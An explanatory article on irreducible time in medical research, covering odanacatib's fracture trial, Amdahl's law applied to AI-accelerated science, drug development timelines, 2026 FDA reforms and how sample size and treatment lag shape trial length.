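# Irreducible serial time in clinical trials, development and aging research

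## What makes some research time irreducible?

Irreducible research time is calendar time that more thinking, money or parallel work cannot remove from a given study. It exists because researchers often have to observe a process that runs at its own pace, such as a disease progressing, a mouse growing old or a plastic turning brittle. A study's total length doesn't show how much of it is irreducible. A five-year trial may contain one year fixed by biology and four that a larger budget or faster administration could have cut. Estimating how much faster medicine can advance therefore requires separating irreducible time from avoidable delay.

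The drug company Merck developed odanacatib, a once-weekly tablet, to treat osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones until they break easily. In the main trial of whether it prevented fractures, a computer randomly assigned 16,713 postmenopausal women to odanacatib or a placebo (a dummy tablet). This *randomisation* makes the two groups alike, apart from chance differences, in age, frailty and even traits that nobody thought to measure. The women on placebo form the *control group*, and their fractures show what would have happened without the drug. Fractures are the trial's *clinical endpoint*, an outcome that patients feel or that determines whether they survive. *Follow-up* is the period during which researchers track a participant after she joins.

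Most of the wait was for broken hips. The trial's designers calculated that 237 women had to break one before they could reliably detect a 35 percent cut in the risk. Hip fractures are rare even in this group: about 190 occurred in roughly three years among the 16,071 women whose data Merck used, or some four a year for every thousand women. With 1,000 participants Merck would have waited around sixty years for its 237 fractures, and the women were 73 on average when they joined. This is *accumulation time*, the wait for enough participants or outcomes, and it shrinks as a study gets larger. (Merck stopped early in the end. At 158 fractures an independent committee judged the benefit already clear.)

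*Lag time* is the delay between a cause and its observable effect. Odanacatib slows the breakdown of old bone, but the skeleton takes time to become stronger. Bisphosphonates, an older class of bone drug, give an idea of how long this can take. *A primer of bone metastases management in breast cancer patients* reports that in patients whose breast cancer had spread to the skeleton, trials found significant benefits only after six months of treatment. Some of those six months may be accumulation rather than lag, since a difference becomes statistically significant only once enough patients have had complications. If the same trial had ten times as many people, complications would accumulate faster, and whatever delay remained would be lag.

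*Administrative time* comes from contracts, approvals, data handling and the gaps between studies. It can be hard to tell apart from observation time. A regulator asked Merck to begin with a smaller group, so the company enrolled 1,499 women by March 2008 and let the other 15,214 join only from January 2009, after a committee had reviewed nine months of safety data. Most of that pause was observation time, though it looks administrative on a project plan. Faster review could not have shortened the nine months needed to observe side effects, although one can dispute whether the regulator should have asked for the pause.

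### Nine women and nine trial sites

Pregnancy is the standard example of work that can't be sped up. The computer scientist Frederick Brooks made it famous in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), a book about late software projects, though Popik's *It takes nine months to make a baby* traces the saying to William Knudsen, who oversaw American war production in the early 1940s. Brooks's point was that whether more workers speed up a task depends on how the task is structured. Workers can divide up the reaping of wheat because no one's row depends on anyone else's, but a pregnancy can't be divided because each stage starts from the one before. Nine pregnant women will produce nine babies in nine months, so adding women increases the number of babies without making the first one arrive sooner.

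Sites can enrol participants in parallel, because a woman in Denmark can join a trial whether or not a woman in Peru has joined. Nine sites therefore recruit about nine times as fast as one. Merck used 387 sites in 40 countries and enrolled its 15,214 later participants in eleven months. A single clinic recruiting at the average site's pace would have needed about 350 years. Adding participants does not shorten each woman's follow-up, however, because no one else can complete part of it for her.

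The *Protocol for a randomized controlled trial to compare bone-loading exercises with risedronate* lays out a five-year plan for a smaller trial of exercise and risedronate, a bisphosphonate, in women with moderately thin bones. The first six months go to hiring, writing manuals and getting ethics approval. Enrolment then runs until month 45, at about nine women a month. The last woman to join needs another twelve months to finish the trial, and analysis and writing up take the final three.

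With nine times as many sites, enrolment would drop from 39 months to a little over four, and the whole study from 60 months to about 25. If the administrative work also took no time, the study would last about 16 months. With unlimited sites as well, every woman could start on the same day, but the study would still last twelve months, which is its irreducible time.

The first step in that calculation is somewhat optimistic. Brooks also observed that added workers need training and have to coordinate with one another, which can cancel the gain from dividing the work. New trial sites have similar overhead. Each one needs its own contract and trained staff, so adding sites to shorten accumulation time also adds administrative time.

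### When one study has to wait for another

The waits described so far all occur within a single study. Drug development involves several studies in sequence. *Step 3*, a patient guide from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes this sequence as three phases before approval.

| Phase | Participants | Usual length | What researchers learn | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | Which doses people tolerate; immediate side effects | About 70% |
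| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | More about safety; how to design phase 3 | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Whether the drug benefits patients; less common side effects | 25–30% |

At the long end, the phases add up to more than six years, not counting any gaps between them. They run in sequence because of *serial dependence*, which means that researchers cannot design one study until they know the result of an earlier one. Merck chose a weekly dose of 50 milligrams of odanacatib after looking at twelve months of bone-density measurements from its phase 2 trial. Until then, nobody knew which dose to give the 16,713 women in phase 3. Lag times therefore add up, so if three studies each have a year of unavoidable follow-up, and the second and third each need the previous result, the programme takes at least three years, however many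 people take part.

A company could shorten this sequence somewhat by spending more. It could start phase 3 immediately, testing several guessed doses and dropping those that turn out wrong. By the FDA's percentages, only about 23% of drugs that enter phase 1 reach phase 3. A company that routinely skipped ahead would therefore pay for more than four times as many phase 3 trials, which are its largest, and most of the extra participants would be taking drugs that earlier testing would have ruled out. The main obstacle is the risk to those people. Running the phases in sequence is partly a choice, though mostly one that few people would want to change.

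### The arithmetic of a fixed wait

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, put the effect of a fixed wait into one line:

Total research time = (compressible time ÷ acceleration factor) + non-compressible time

Compressible time is time spent on work that people or machines can do faster, and the acceleration factor is how many times faster they do it. Non-compressible time stays the same because it depends on biological processes such as cell division and tumour growth. It is close to what Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, calls the "speed of the outside world".

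Their example is a hypothetical three-year project, the size of a typical PhD. Of its 36 months, 24 are cognitive work such as reading, planning, analysis and writing. The other 12 are laboratory work, including 3 months of biological waiting. They assume that a future, very capable AI would make cognitive work 100 times faster and laboratory work 25 times faster, except for the waiting, which stays fixed. The 24 months of cognitive work become 0.24 months, the 9 months of other laboratory work become 0.36, and the waiting still takes 3. The total is 3.6 months, a tenfold acceleration, and biological waiting grows from 8 percent of the project to 83 percent.

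As the acceleration factors grow without limit, the first term of the formula approaches zero while the second stays at 3 months, so the project can never go more than 36 ÷ 3 = 12 times faster. Doubling the AI's speedup to 200 times for thinking and 50 times for laboratory work would cut the total only from 3.6 months to 3.3. Halving the biological wait instead would cut it to 2.1. Once the accelerated work takes less than a month, cutting a month from the fixed term saves more time than any further speedup elsewhere.

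In computing, this ceiling is called Amdahl's law, after an argument about multiprocessor machines in Amdahl's *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* (1967). If half of a program has to run step by step, the whole program can run at most twice as fast, however many processors share the other half. HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015) recounts Amdahl's estimate that about 40 percent of instructions in the programs of the day were inherently sequential, and that engineers might halve that share but could hardly cut it to a third. On that estimate, parallel computing could make programs at most five to seven times faster. Duraisamy's *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* applies the same law to whole fields of research. If AI can speed up a fraction f of the work, the overall speedup is limited to 1/(1 − f). Duraisamy guesses that f is about 90 percent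 in pure mathematics, which allows a tenfold speedup, and perhaps 30 percent in commercial aviation, which allows a 1.4-fold one.

The formula's arithmetic is correct, but its result depends on the values used. The laboratory example assumes that 3 of 36 months are fixed, which limits the speedup to twelvefold. The exercise trial has 12 fixed months in 60, so its limit is fivefold. Hebenstreit and colleagues also count only biological waiting as fixed, so they treat ethics approval and peer review as tasks that go 100 times faster, although they cite average approval times of 50 to 138 days. If AI does not shorten even 50 days of approval, the total in their example rises from 3.6 months to about 5.2, and the gain falls from tenfold to sevenfold. Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and treat a wait as fixed when it could be shortened. Experts in their survey described both taking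 blood from 200 people and looking for an effect three months after an intervention as fixed waits, but a larger staff could shorten the first.

A more basic objection to Amdahl's law also applies to medicine. The law assumes a job of fixed size, but people who get a bigger machine tend to give it a bigger job. A research system with far more thinking and money might not finish any one trial much sooner, but it could run many more trials in parallel, and more good drugs would then reach patients each year. The ceiling applies to the time it takes to answer one question and has little bearing on how many questions researchers can pursue at once. Forecasts of faster medical progress are often unclear about which of the two would improve. Duraisamy also cautions that the fractions themselves may change once better tools exist.

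### Irreducible for which question?

A wait is irreducible only relative to a question and a method, so it can change when either does. In December 2025 the FDA (2025) accepted the change in a woman's hip bone density after 24 months as a surrogate endpoint for osteoporosis drugs, meaning that trials can measure it in place of the clinical endpoint, fractures. These trials don't have to wait for fractures to accumulate, because bone density can be measured in every participant, while very few break a hip. According to *Why Validating an Endpoint Took Twelve Years*, from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), they should need 500 to 1,000 people where fracture trials needed 10,000 to 16,000. The reduction in calendar time is smaller, because the FDA puts the length of fracture trials at two to five years, and each woman still needs two years between her first and last scans.

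Finding out whether a drug prevents fractures takes as long as it ever did, and measuring bone density doesn't settle the question. Fluoride made bone denser but also more brittle, and it failed to reduce fractures, as IFP recounts. Odanacatib increased bone density and roughly halved hip fractures, but Merck abandoned it after a twelve-year programme because it raised the risk of stroke. In the main part of the trial, 136 women on the drug had strokes, against 104 on placebo, with about 8,000 women in each group. At those rates, a trial of 1,000 women would have recorded about eight strokes on odanacatib and six on placebo, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

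## Where do the years between a drug's discovery and its approval go?

A new drug typically spends eight to ten years in human trials and regulatory review. Laboratory and animal tests take two or three years before that, and research on the molecule the drug acts on often begins decades earlier. Most published statistics cover only the time from the first human trial to approval, because the dates of both events are recorded.

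### How long do trials and review take?

*Clinical development times for innovative drugs* (Brown, Wobst and colleagues, 2022) uses dates from FDA review documents for 405 drugs that the agency approved between 2010 and 2020. The median time from first human trial to approval was 8.3 years, and it stayed about the same throughout the decade. Individual times ranged from under three years to more than twenty.

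The Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), an American industry group, puts the total at 10.5 years for 2011–2020: 2.3 years in phase 1, 3.6 in phase 2, 3.3 in phase 3 and 1.3 in review. Part of the difference is that BIO reports averages, and a few drugs that take fifteen or twenty years raise an average considerably but barely affect a median. *Timelines of translational science* (McNamee, Walsh and Ledley, 2017) reports a median of 8 years and an average of 9.4 for drugs approved between 2010 and 2014.

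*Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs* (Demirci, Knicley and Fiorentino, 2024) puts clinical development at 7.2 years for 72 *orphan drugs*, which treat diseases that affect fewer than 200,000 Americans. That figure runs only until the company applies for approval. The FDA's review took a median of 244 days, so counting to approval would give about 7.9 years. Adding up the phases would overstate development time because they overlap. Companies often keep running small phase 1 trials after phase 2 has begun. For a typical drug, phase 1 trials spanned 5.4 years, phase 2 trials 5.4 and phase 3 trials 2.7, a total of 13.5 years in a 7.2-year programme.

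Demirci and colleagues contrast their 7.2 years with 10.6 years for orphan drugs from the previous decade, but much of that improvement may come from differences in how the two figures were calculated. The older figure runs to approval. It also appears to be an estimate for an orphan drug that got no expedited treatment from the FDA (Brown's 9.1 years for a typical drug, plus 1.5 for orphan status), while 90 percent of the newer drugs got some.

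IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drug makers, gives the highest recent median time from phase 1 to approval, 10 years in 2025, based on the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). Brian O'Dwyer, who heads IQVIA's clinical development business, gives 9.7 years for 2023 and 8.9 for 2024 in Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). The jump of more than a year between 2024 and 2025 probably doesn't mean that companies suddenly became slower, since each programme lasts about a decade. The estimate for 2024 also changed between editions, from 9.3 years in IQVIA's *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (2025) to 8.9 in the later one.

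Smith, Hart and colleagues also work at IQVIA, but in *Accelerating Drug Development* they followed individual drugs from the first phase 1 trial to the first approval anywhere in the world. They found a median of about 8 years for 2020–2024. They stress that these are actual durations rather than composite averages, which suggests that the ten-year figure combines the typical lengths of separate trials and the gaps between them.

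IQVIA has a commercial interest in the subject too. O'Dwyer's article blames delays on planning and staffing, and recommends the kind of help that his company sells. Its figures may still be right, but academic researchers have found a much smaller change. AJMC's *Drug Development-to-Reimbursement Timelines Show Little Progress Over a Decade* (2026) describes a *JAMA Health Forum* study of 519 drugs. The median time from first human trial to coverage by Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, was 9.0 years for drugs approved between 2014 and mid-2017 and 9.35 years for those approved from mid-2021 to 2024.

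| Source | Drugs | Clock starts | Clock stops | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | 405 US approvals, 2010–2020 | First human trial | US approval | 8.3 (median) |
| BIO | Programmes, 2011–2020 | Phase 1 | Approval | 10.5 (average) |
| Demirci and colleagues | 72 orphan drugs, 2020–2023 | First recorded trial | First US or EU application | 7.2 (median) |
| Smith and colleagues | First approvals worldwide, 2020–2024 | Phase 1 | First approval | About 8 (median) |
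| IQVIA | Programmes, 2025 | Phase 1 | Approval | 10 (median) |
| AJMC | 519 US approvals, 2014–2024 | First human trial | Medicare coverage | 9.3 (median) |
| McNamee and colleagues | 102 US approvals, 2010–2014 | Rapid growth of research on the target | US approval | 36 (median) |

A successful drug seems to take about eight years from first trial to approval, with little sign of improvement. These figures mostly exclude drugs that fail.

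### The decades before the first trial

The 36 years in the last row are counted from a much earlier point, when publications on the drug's *target*, the molecule in the body that the drug acts on, began to grow rapidly. Publications on a new target usually grow slowly at first, then exponentially, then level off. McNamee and colleagues counted the publications on each drug's target and fitted a curve to the counts to date the start and end of rapid growth. The targets of 102 drugs followed this pattern. The median start was 1974. Measured from the start, rapid growth ended after 25 years, the first human trial came after 28 and approval came after 36.

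That start is earlier than what most people would call a discovery. For ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, the curve takes off in 1976, about a decade before researchers identified the protein the drug acts on. McNamee and colleagues also cite an earlier study that counted from the first publication describing a target or a promising compound and found a median of 22 years.

Little of this period is irreducible in the way a twelve-month follow-up is. Many steps do have to happen in order, since chemists can't design a molecule to act on a protein that nobody has identified. But a publication curve can't be used to distinguish years of necessary work from years in which nobody had the money or the idea to take the next step. Waiting for the science to mature did seem to save time in trials. Drugs that entered trials after research on their target had levelled off spent an average of 8.5 years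 there, compared with 11.5 for drugs that entered earlier. McNamee and colleagues caution that this doesn't establish a cause, and their sample contains only drugs that succeeded.

The last step before human trials is better documented. ASPE, a policy office in the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), cites averages of 31 months for non-clinical work and 95 months for the clinical phase. Young companies can take longer to reach human trials. *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* (Odouard, Kang and colleagues, 2025) covers nine startups that kept ownership of their drugs until approval. The median time was 5.1 years from first financing to the start of phase 1, and 7.9 years from there to approval. The time from financing to phase 1 varied widely, and it was negative for some companies because they had taken over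 a drug that a university was already testing.

### How much of the ten years is biology?

No published dataset divides drug development into administrative, accumulation and lag time. We can attempt a rough division with IQVIA's figures, because they cover some of the parts as well as the total.

Gaps between trials, or *inter-trial intervals*, totalled 17 months per programme in 2024 and about 20 in 2025. Median enrolment in 2025 took 16.3 months, so a programme with three trials in a row would spend about 49 months recruiting. Regulatory review takes roughly a year. Subtracting the gaps, recruitment and review from ten years leaves 39 months.

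| Part of a ten-year programme | Months | Main kind of time |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment in three successive trials | 49 | Accumulation |
| Gaps between trials | 20 | Mostly administrative |
| Regulatory review | 12 | Administrative |
| Opening sites, treatment, follow-up, data analysis | 39 | Lag, accumulation and administrative |

This estimate is approximate because medians can't strictly be added, and the breakdown will differ between a drug for a slow disease and an antibiotic. Still, most of the lag time has to fall in the last row, which also includes work such as opening sites and cleaning data. Lag time probably makes up less than a third of the total.

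Enrolment takes the most time. IQVIA attributes the increase in enrolment time in 2025 largely to the number of cancer trials. Cancer trials recruited slightly faster than the year before, but they are slower than other trials and made up more of the total, so the overall median rose. According to HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a plan for speeding up American research, more than 70 percent of cancer patients would be willing to receive treatment in a trial, but fewer than 5 percent do. Doctors have to find eligible patients and explain the trial to them, usually without pay for the extra time, and many patients live far from a hospital that runs trials.

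Rare diseases have a real shortage of patients, and a bigger budget can't create more. Brown and colleagues estimate that orphan status adds 1.5 years to development, other things being equal, even though the trials are smaller. They suggest that companies struggle to find patients, know too little about how the disease normally progresses, and may have to develop new endpoints before they can measure a benefit.

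The gaps have been growing for longer than IQVIA's recent figures show. *Characterizing White Space in the Quest to Drive Development Speed* (Ken Getz of Tufts University, Applied Clinical Trials, 2021) describes an analysis of drugs approved between 2008 and 2018 without an expedited review. In 82 percent of programmes, phase 3 began after phase 2 had ended, and the gap averaged 17 months. The average rose from 12 months for approvals in 2008–2013 to 21.6 months for those in 2014–2018. The two phases overlapped in the other 18 percent, so the gap is avoidable for some drugs.

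The gap isn't all paperwork, though. Executives told the Tufts group that they spend the time consulting regulators, interpreting phase 2 results and reaching agreement inside the company. One company said the back-and-forth over the phase 3 plan takes four to five months. Others have to learn how to manufacture the commercial version of the drug in quantity, which can take months or years. Companies could start some of this work earlier, but they would risk wasting money if phase 2 fails. The choice of a phase 3 dose generally has to wait for phase 2 results, as it did with odanacatib.

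The total can vary widely between drugs for the same disease. Vertex, an American company, took 1,043 days to get the cystic fibrosis drug elexacaftor from the opening of its US trial application to approval. Its three earlier drugs for the disease each took more than 2,000 days. Brown and colleagues credit experience and greater certainty about what the regulator wanted. A stronger drug can also show its effect in a smaller trial, so experience may not explain the whole difference.

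*Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases* reports a median clinical development time of 7.3 years for products that won European approval. The range runs from eight months for two COVID-19 vaccines to 223 months for oritavancin, an antibiotic for skin infections. Oritavancin's makers had to adjust the manufacturing process several times, and an earlier owner withdrew its application. Waiting for skin infections to heal can account for only a small part of those eighteen years.

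### Is 45 percent of development "dead time"?

In April 2026 Marty Makary, then head of the FDA, told reporters that 45 percent of the time between a phase 1 trial and the application for approval is "dead time". Government Executive (2026) quotes him describing it as a period of "paperwork and other tasks, many of which are tedious", and Healthcare Brew's *Experts are cautiously excited about ‘real-time’ FDA clinical trials* adds that "there is no ongoing clinical trial" during it. Axios' *FDA to use AI to track clinical trials in real time* (2026) attributes the number to Makary and cites no study, and the FDA's press release that day omits it. HHS's TrialBlazer plan also contains a 45 percent figure, but it is the share of changes to trial plans that companies could have avoided.

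The published measurements point to a lower share than Makary's 45 percent. IQVIA's 20 months of gaps between trials are a little under a fifth of the roughly nine years before an application. Business Wire reports a pandemic peak of 32 months in 2022, which is still only about 30 percent. Makary's definition would also include the time between the end of the last trial and the application, which these gaps leave out. But to reach 45 percent of nine years, or 49 months, companies would have to spend about 29 months on average preparing the application after their last trial. That seems long, and the heavy overlap between phases in Demirci's orphan drugs makes it harder to believe that programmes are idle for nearly half their length.

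Even if Makary is right and someone could remove all of the dead time, most of the remaining years would still go to recruiting, treating and following people. About 7.3 of Brown's 8.3 years come before the application. Cutting those by 45 percent leaves four years, and review brings the total to about five. The same calculation reduces IQVIA's ten years to six. Development would be about 1.7 times faster, which would be a large gain for patients.

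Makary was announcing *real-time clinical trials*, which are meant to shorten the gaps. Normally hospitals send their data to the company, which analyses it and reports to the FDA after the trial. In a real-time trial, the company and the FDA agree in advance on which safety signals and endpoints the agency will see as they come in. Regulators could then be ready to discuss the next phase when the current one ends. The FDA started with two cancer trials, AstraZeneca's phase 2 trial in mantle cell lymphoma and Amgen's phase 1b trial in small cell lung cancer. By the time of the announcement, the agency had received and checked signals from AstraZeneca's trial, while Amgen was still choosing sites.

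Faster data would help with only some causes of the gap, and wouldn't help a company that can't yet manufacture enough of the drug. In *FDA Announces New Real-Time Clinical Trial Initiative to Expedite Development*, Tobolowsky and Valentine (2026), two lawyers who advise drug companies, also doubt that the delay in analysis is the main problem. They argue that raw data contain errors that cleaning removes, and that repeated looks at incomplete results raise the risk of a false conclusion. They also ask how the FDA could discuss the data with a company that isn't supposed to know the results yet. In their experience, formal meetings with the agency speed up development because a conversation can resolve an objection that more data did not.

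### What could the other 2026 reforms save?

Operation TrialBlazer is mainly about the period before the first human trial. A company must file an application, called an IND, before it can test a new drug in people in the US. HHS reports that companies take an average of 380 days between asking the FDA for a preliminary meeting and submitting an IND. The FDA believes companies could save up to 6 to 12 months by preparing only the data a phase 1 trial needs.

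Some companies submit more than six months of data on whether a drug stays stable in storage, although the FDA asks only for enough to cover the length of the trial. That data takes more than six months to collect, and a short phase 1 trial doesn't need that much. HHS also wants to drop animal toxicity studies that add little.

The agency expects a saving of 6 to 12 months, but neither the plan nor the FDA page that repeats this figure includes data to support it. Companies that already submit only what they need would presumably save less. The expected saving would shorten the total time by 5 to 10 percent, based on ASPE's averages of 31 months before trials and 95 months in them. Statistics that start with the first human trial wouldn't reflect it.

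HHS cites Australia as a faster alternative. Under its Clinical Trial Notification system, an ethics committee reviews the trial and the company then notifies the national regulator, which doesn't do its own scientific assessment. HHS says that approval can take as little as 21 to 28 days and that trials begin within 70 days of the final protocol, the document describing how the trial will run.

The FDA's formal timeline is not much longer than Australia's, since an IND takes effect 30 days after the agency receives it. Ethics review and hospital contracts account for more of the difference, and can add as much as 13 months in the US. In trials without federal funding, dozens of hospitals may each have their own ethics board review the same document. The FDA is considering a rule that would require a single board for the whole trial. Based on HHS's figures, such a change could save more time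 than copying Australia's notification system, although hospital contracts would still need to be negotiated.

A third reform came in February 2026, when the FDA made one trial the default instead of the traditional two large trials that each showed a benefit. Its revised draft guidance explains when one rigorous trial plus other confirmatory evidence can be enough. This could save a lot of money and recruitment effort, but it removes a whole trial from the timeline only if the company would have run the two trials one after the other. If they would have run at the same time, dropping one does little more than remove the competition for patients.

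Cancer drugs give some indication of the effect, because companies have long relied on single trials for them. In the *JAMA Health Forum* study, cancer drugs took a median of 7.9 years from first human trial to Medicare coverage, compared with 9.3 years for all drugs. The researchers attribute part of this 1.4-year difference to single trials. It can't all come from needing one trial fewer, because cancer trials also rely heavily on surrogate endpoints. The researchers also warn that approving drugs on limited evidence may mean withdrawing some of them later.

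By early December 2026 the FDA had reported no measured time saving from any of these efforts. AstraZeneca's real-time trial had shown that the data connection works, but not that it shortens a trial. The agency had planned to choose participants in August for a larger real-time pilot, and companies and academics had asked it for specific goals and metrics, according to RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*.

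The TrialBlazer pilot, which is newer still, pairs companies with research institutions that help prepare the IND, and lets the FDA review each part as it is ready. The agency first mentioned the pilot in June and formally announced it in September (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*). Applications closed on October 30. In November, acting commissioner Kyle Diamantas said there was strong interest in the pilot (RAPS, *Acting FDA commissioner touts strong interest in early-stage trial pilot*).

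Approval statistics won't show for years whether any of this worked. At Brown's median, a drug that enters phase 1 in 2027 would be approved in 2035. Any effect would appear much sooner in the time from a finished protocol to the first patient, if the FDA publishes that figure.

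## When does enrolling more patients make a trial shorter?

Enrolling more patients makes a trial shorter when researchers are mainly waiting for enough outcomes to occur. It helps much less when they are waiting for a treatment to start working or for a slow disease to get measurably worse. Most trials involve more than one of these waits, so doubling enrollment usually shortens a trial, but by less than half.

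### How many events does a trial need?

Many large trials are *event-driven*, meaning they end once a set number of participants have had the event the treatment is meant to prevent, such as a heart attack or a fracture. The number depends on how large an effect the researchers want to detect. They usually express the effect as a *hazard ratio*, the rate of events in the treated group divided by the rate in the control group. At a hazard ratio of 0.75, treated people have events at three-quarters of the control group's rate.

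For two groups of equal size, Schoenfeld's formula, which *Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models* sets out in its general form, gives the number of events:

events = 4(z_α/2 + z_β)² ÷ (ln HR)²

HR is the hazard ratio and ln is the natural logarithm. The two z values depend on the risk of error the researchers accept. With a 5 percent risk of declaring a difference where none exists, z_α/2 is 1.96. With 90 percent *power*, meaning a 90 percent chance of detecting the effect if it is real, z_β is 1.28.

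The formula follows from the standard error of the measured ln HR, which is roughly how far chance typically moves the measurement. This standard error is about 2 divided by the square root of the number of events. For 90 percent power, the true ln HR has to lie 1.96 + 1.28 = 3.24 standard errors from zero, and solving for the number of events gives the formula. The number of patients doesn't appear in it, so extra patients help only by producing events faster.

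The formula gives 508 events for a hazard ratio of 0.75 and 88 for a hazard ratio of 0.5. *An approach to trial design and analysis* gets 509 events for a hazard ratio of 0.75, and 763 patients to produce them. The formula gives 227 events to detect a 35 percent cut in hip fractures, close to the 237 Merck planned for with odanacatib.

Suppose that 5 percent of participants have an event each year, averaged over both groups, and that everyone joins on the same day. Then accumulating 508 events, not counting any other part of the trial, takes about 2.1 years with 5,000 people, six months with 20,000 and five weeks with 100,000.

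Nobody can enrol 100,000 people in a day, but recruitment can be fast. *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test* reports that 142,826 people consented in 10.5 months to join NHS-Galleri, an English trial of a blood test for many kinds of cancer. A drug trial that recruited at that pace, with the same 5 percent event rate, would reach 508 events in a little over four months, after enrolling about 57,000 people.

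### What if the drug takes a year to work?

The five-week trial works only if the drug acts from the first day. If the drug takes a year to act, all 508 events happen before it has any effect, and the researchers find no difference between the groups.

A smaller trial would be more likely to detect the effect. With 5,000 people, nearly half of the 508 events fall in the first year, and the chance of detecting the effect drops from 90 percent to about 40 percent. With 2,000 people, the trial takes almost six years, but only a fifth of the events fall in the first year, so the chance is about 75 percent. *The Inverse Log-Rank Test* makes the general point that when a treatment acts late, power may not rise with sample size.

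Researchers who know about the lag can avoid this by counting only the events after it, but they then have to wait out the year before they start counting.

| Participants | Wait for 508 events | Wait if the drug takes a year to act |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.1 years | 3.3 years |
| 20,000 | 6 months | 1.5 years |
| 100,000 | 5 weeks | 1.1 years |

A trial with twenty times as many people would finish in about a twentieth of the time if there were no lag, but with the lag it takes a third of the time. The lag also keeps the wait from falling below a year, however many people enroll.

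Cancer immunotherapies, which stimulate a patient's immune system to attack the tumour, often have a lag like this. In a trial of ipilimumab, a melanoma drug, the survival curves, which show the share of patients still alive over time, did not separate until about four months. *Trial Design for Cancer Immunotherapy* describes such delays as frequent but not universal.

In *Statistical issues and challenges in immuno-oncology* (2013), Chen, a statistician at Bristol-Myers Squibb, simulated how a shorter lag affects a typical cancer trial. The simulation assumed that 680 patients would join over 34 months and that the trial would reach its 512 events after 48 months. When the drug took three months to act, power fell from 90 percent to 70 percent. At the halfway point, the chance of stopping because the drug was clearly working fell from 25 percent to 6 percent, and the chance of wrongly giving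 up on it rose from 1 percent to 8 percent.

Chen also simulated a drug that cures some patients. When 18 percent of treated patients and 10 percent of control patients became long-term survivors, the trial took 55 months instead of 48, because those patients never have an event.

Researchers who discount early events could miss real harm. In some immunotherapy trials, the survival curves cross because treated patients do worse in the first months and better later. Researchers also rarely know the lag in advance. One alternative is to add a test for effects that change over time to the usual comparison. In the example in *An approach to trial design and analysis*, this requires about 20 percent more patients, 919 instead of 763.

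### How long are the delays in practice?

As with the bisphosphonate trials in breast cancer, it's often hard to tell how much of a reported delay is lag. Boonen, Eastell and colleagues (2012) pooled two trials of zoledronic acid, a bisphosphonate infused once a year, in *Time to onset of antifracture efficacy and year‐by‐year persistence of effect*. Among 9,355 women, the drug reduced fractures significantly at twelve months but not at six, so they date the onset of the effect to twelve months.

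But the hazard ratio was already 0.77 at six months, almost the same as the 0.75 at twelve. The reported margins of error imply that the number of fractures roughly doubled, from about 175 by six months to about 365 by twelve. With twice as many women, the six-month result would probably have been significant, so much of this apparent lag was time spent waiting for fractures to accumulate. Some of the lag may have been real, since the reduction was larger in the second year than in the first, although Boonen and colleagues don't treat that difference as firmly established.

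Doctors more often use *time to benefit*, which is how long a group of patients has to take a treatment before it prevents one event. This time gets shorter as the group grows, so it can't be a pure lag time. *Evaluation of Time to Benefit of Statins* (2021) combined eight trials of these cholesterol-lowering drugs, with 65,383 adults. Preventing one heart attack or other major cardiovascular event took 2.5 years when 100 people were treated, 1.3 years with 200 and 0.8 years with 500.

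The benefit of statins does seem to lag, though. Per 100 people, statins prevented 0.3 events by the end of the first year, 1.3 by the third and 2.5 by the fifth, according to NEJM. After the first year, that is about 0.5 to 0.6 more events prevented each year. In an early trial of simvastatin in people with heart disease, the curves for the treatment and control groups separated only after a year, according to *Pharmaco-invasive therapy*. The larger analysis suggests that the drugs do some good before then, and that the delay is months.

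Cancer screening has a much longer lag. It finds tumours that would have killed people years later, so it prevents few deaths at first. Lee, Boscardin and colleagues (2013), in *Time lag to benefit after screening for breast and colorectal cancer*, found that mammography took 10.7 years to prevent one death from breast cancer per 1,000 women. Screening for colorectal cancer with stool tests took 10.3 years to prevent the first death per 1,000 people but only another 4.3 years to prevent the second. If screening had prevented deaths at a constant rate from the start, preventing the second would have taken as long as preventing the first.

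Heijnsdijk, Csanádi and colleagues (2019), in *All‐cause mortality versus cancer‐specific mortality as outcome in cancer screening trials*, simulated how far larger trials could shorten this wait. A breast screening trial with 6,000 women in each group needed 21 years to show fewer deaths from breast cancer, and larger groups cut this to three years. For lung cancer the wait fell from 16 years to three, and for colorectal cancer from 18 to four. They tried groups of up to 600,000 people, so the remaining three or four years are probably mostly lag. The exact figure depends on how fast tumours grow in their model.

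If the endpoint is death from any cause, a trial can also run too long. Everyone dies eventually, so the difference between the groups grows and then disappears. In the lung cancer simulation, with 40,000 people in each group, researchers could detect the difference only between about 11 and 13 years.

In the NHS-Galleri trial, recruitment took less than a year, but participants gave blood once a year for three rounds. *The National Health Service–Galleri multicancer screening trial* dates the last round to July 2024. Researchers then had to wait for cancers to appear, and the first papers came out in September 2026, five years after the trial began. To avoid waiting for deaths, researchers mainly compared how many people were diagnosed with late-stage cancer, and they found no reduction. Gibbs (2026), in *First papers published from major NHS cancer blood test trial*, reports that fewer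 people in the tested group had stage 4 cancer, but there was no difference once stage 3 was included. Results on cancer deaths are still to come.

### Why do Alzheimer's trials take so long?

In most Alzheimer's trials, researchers score each participant's memory and daily functioning every few months and compare the average decline in the two groups, rather than counting events. The number of patients they need is inversely proportional to the square of the difference they want to detect, so to detect a difference half as large, they need four times as many.

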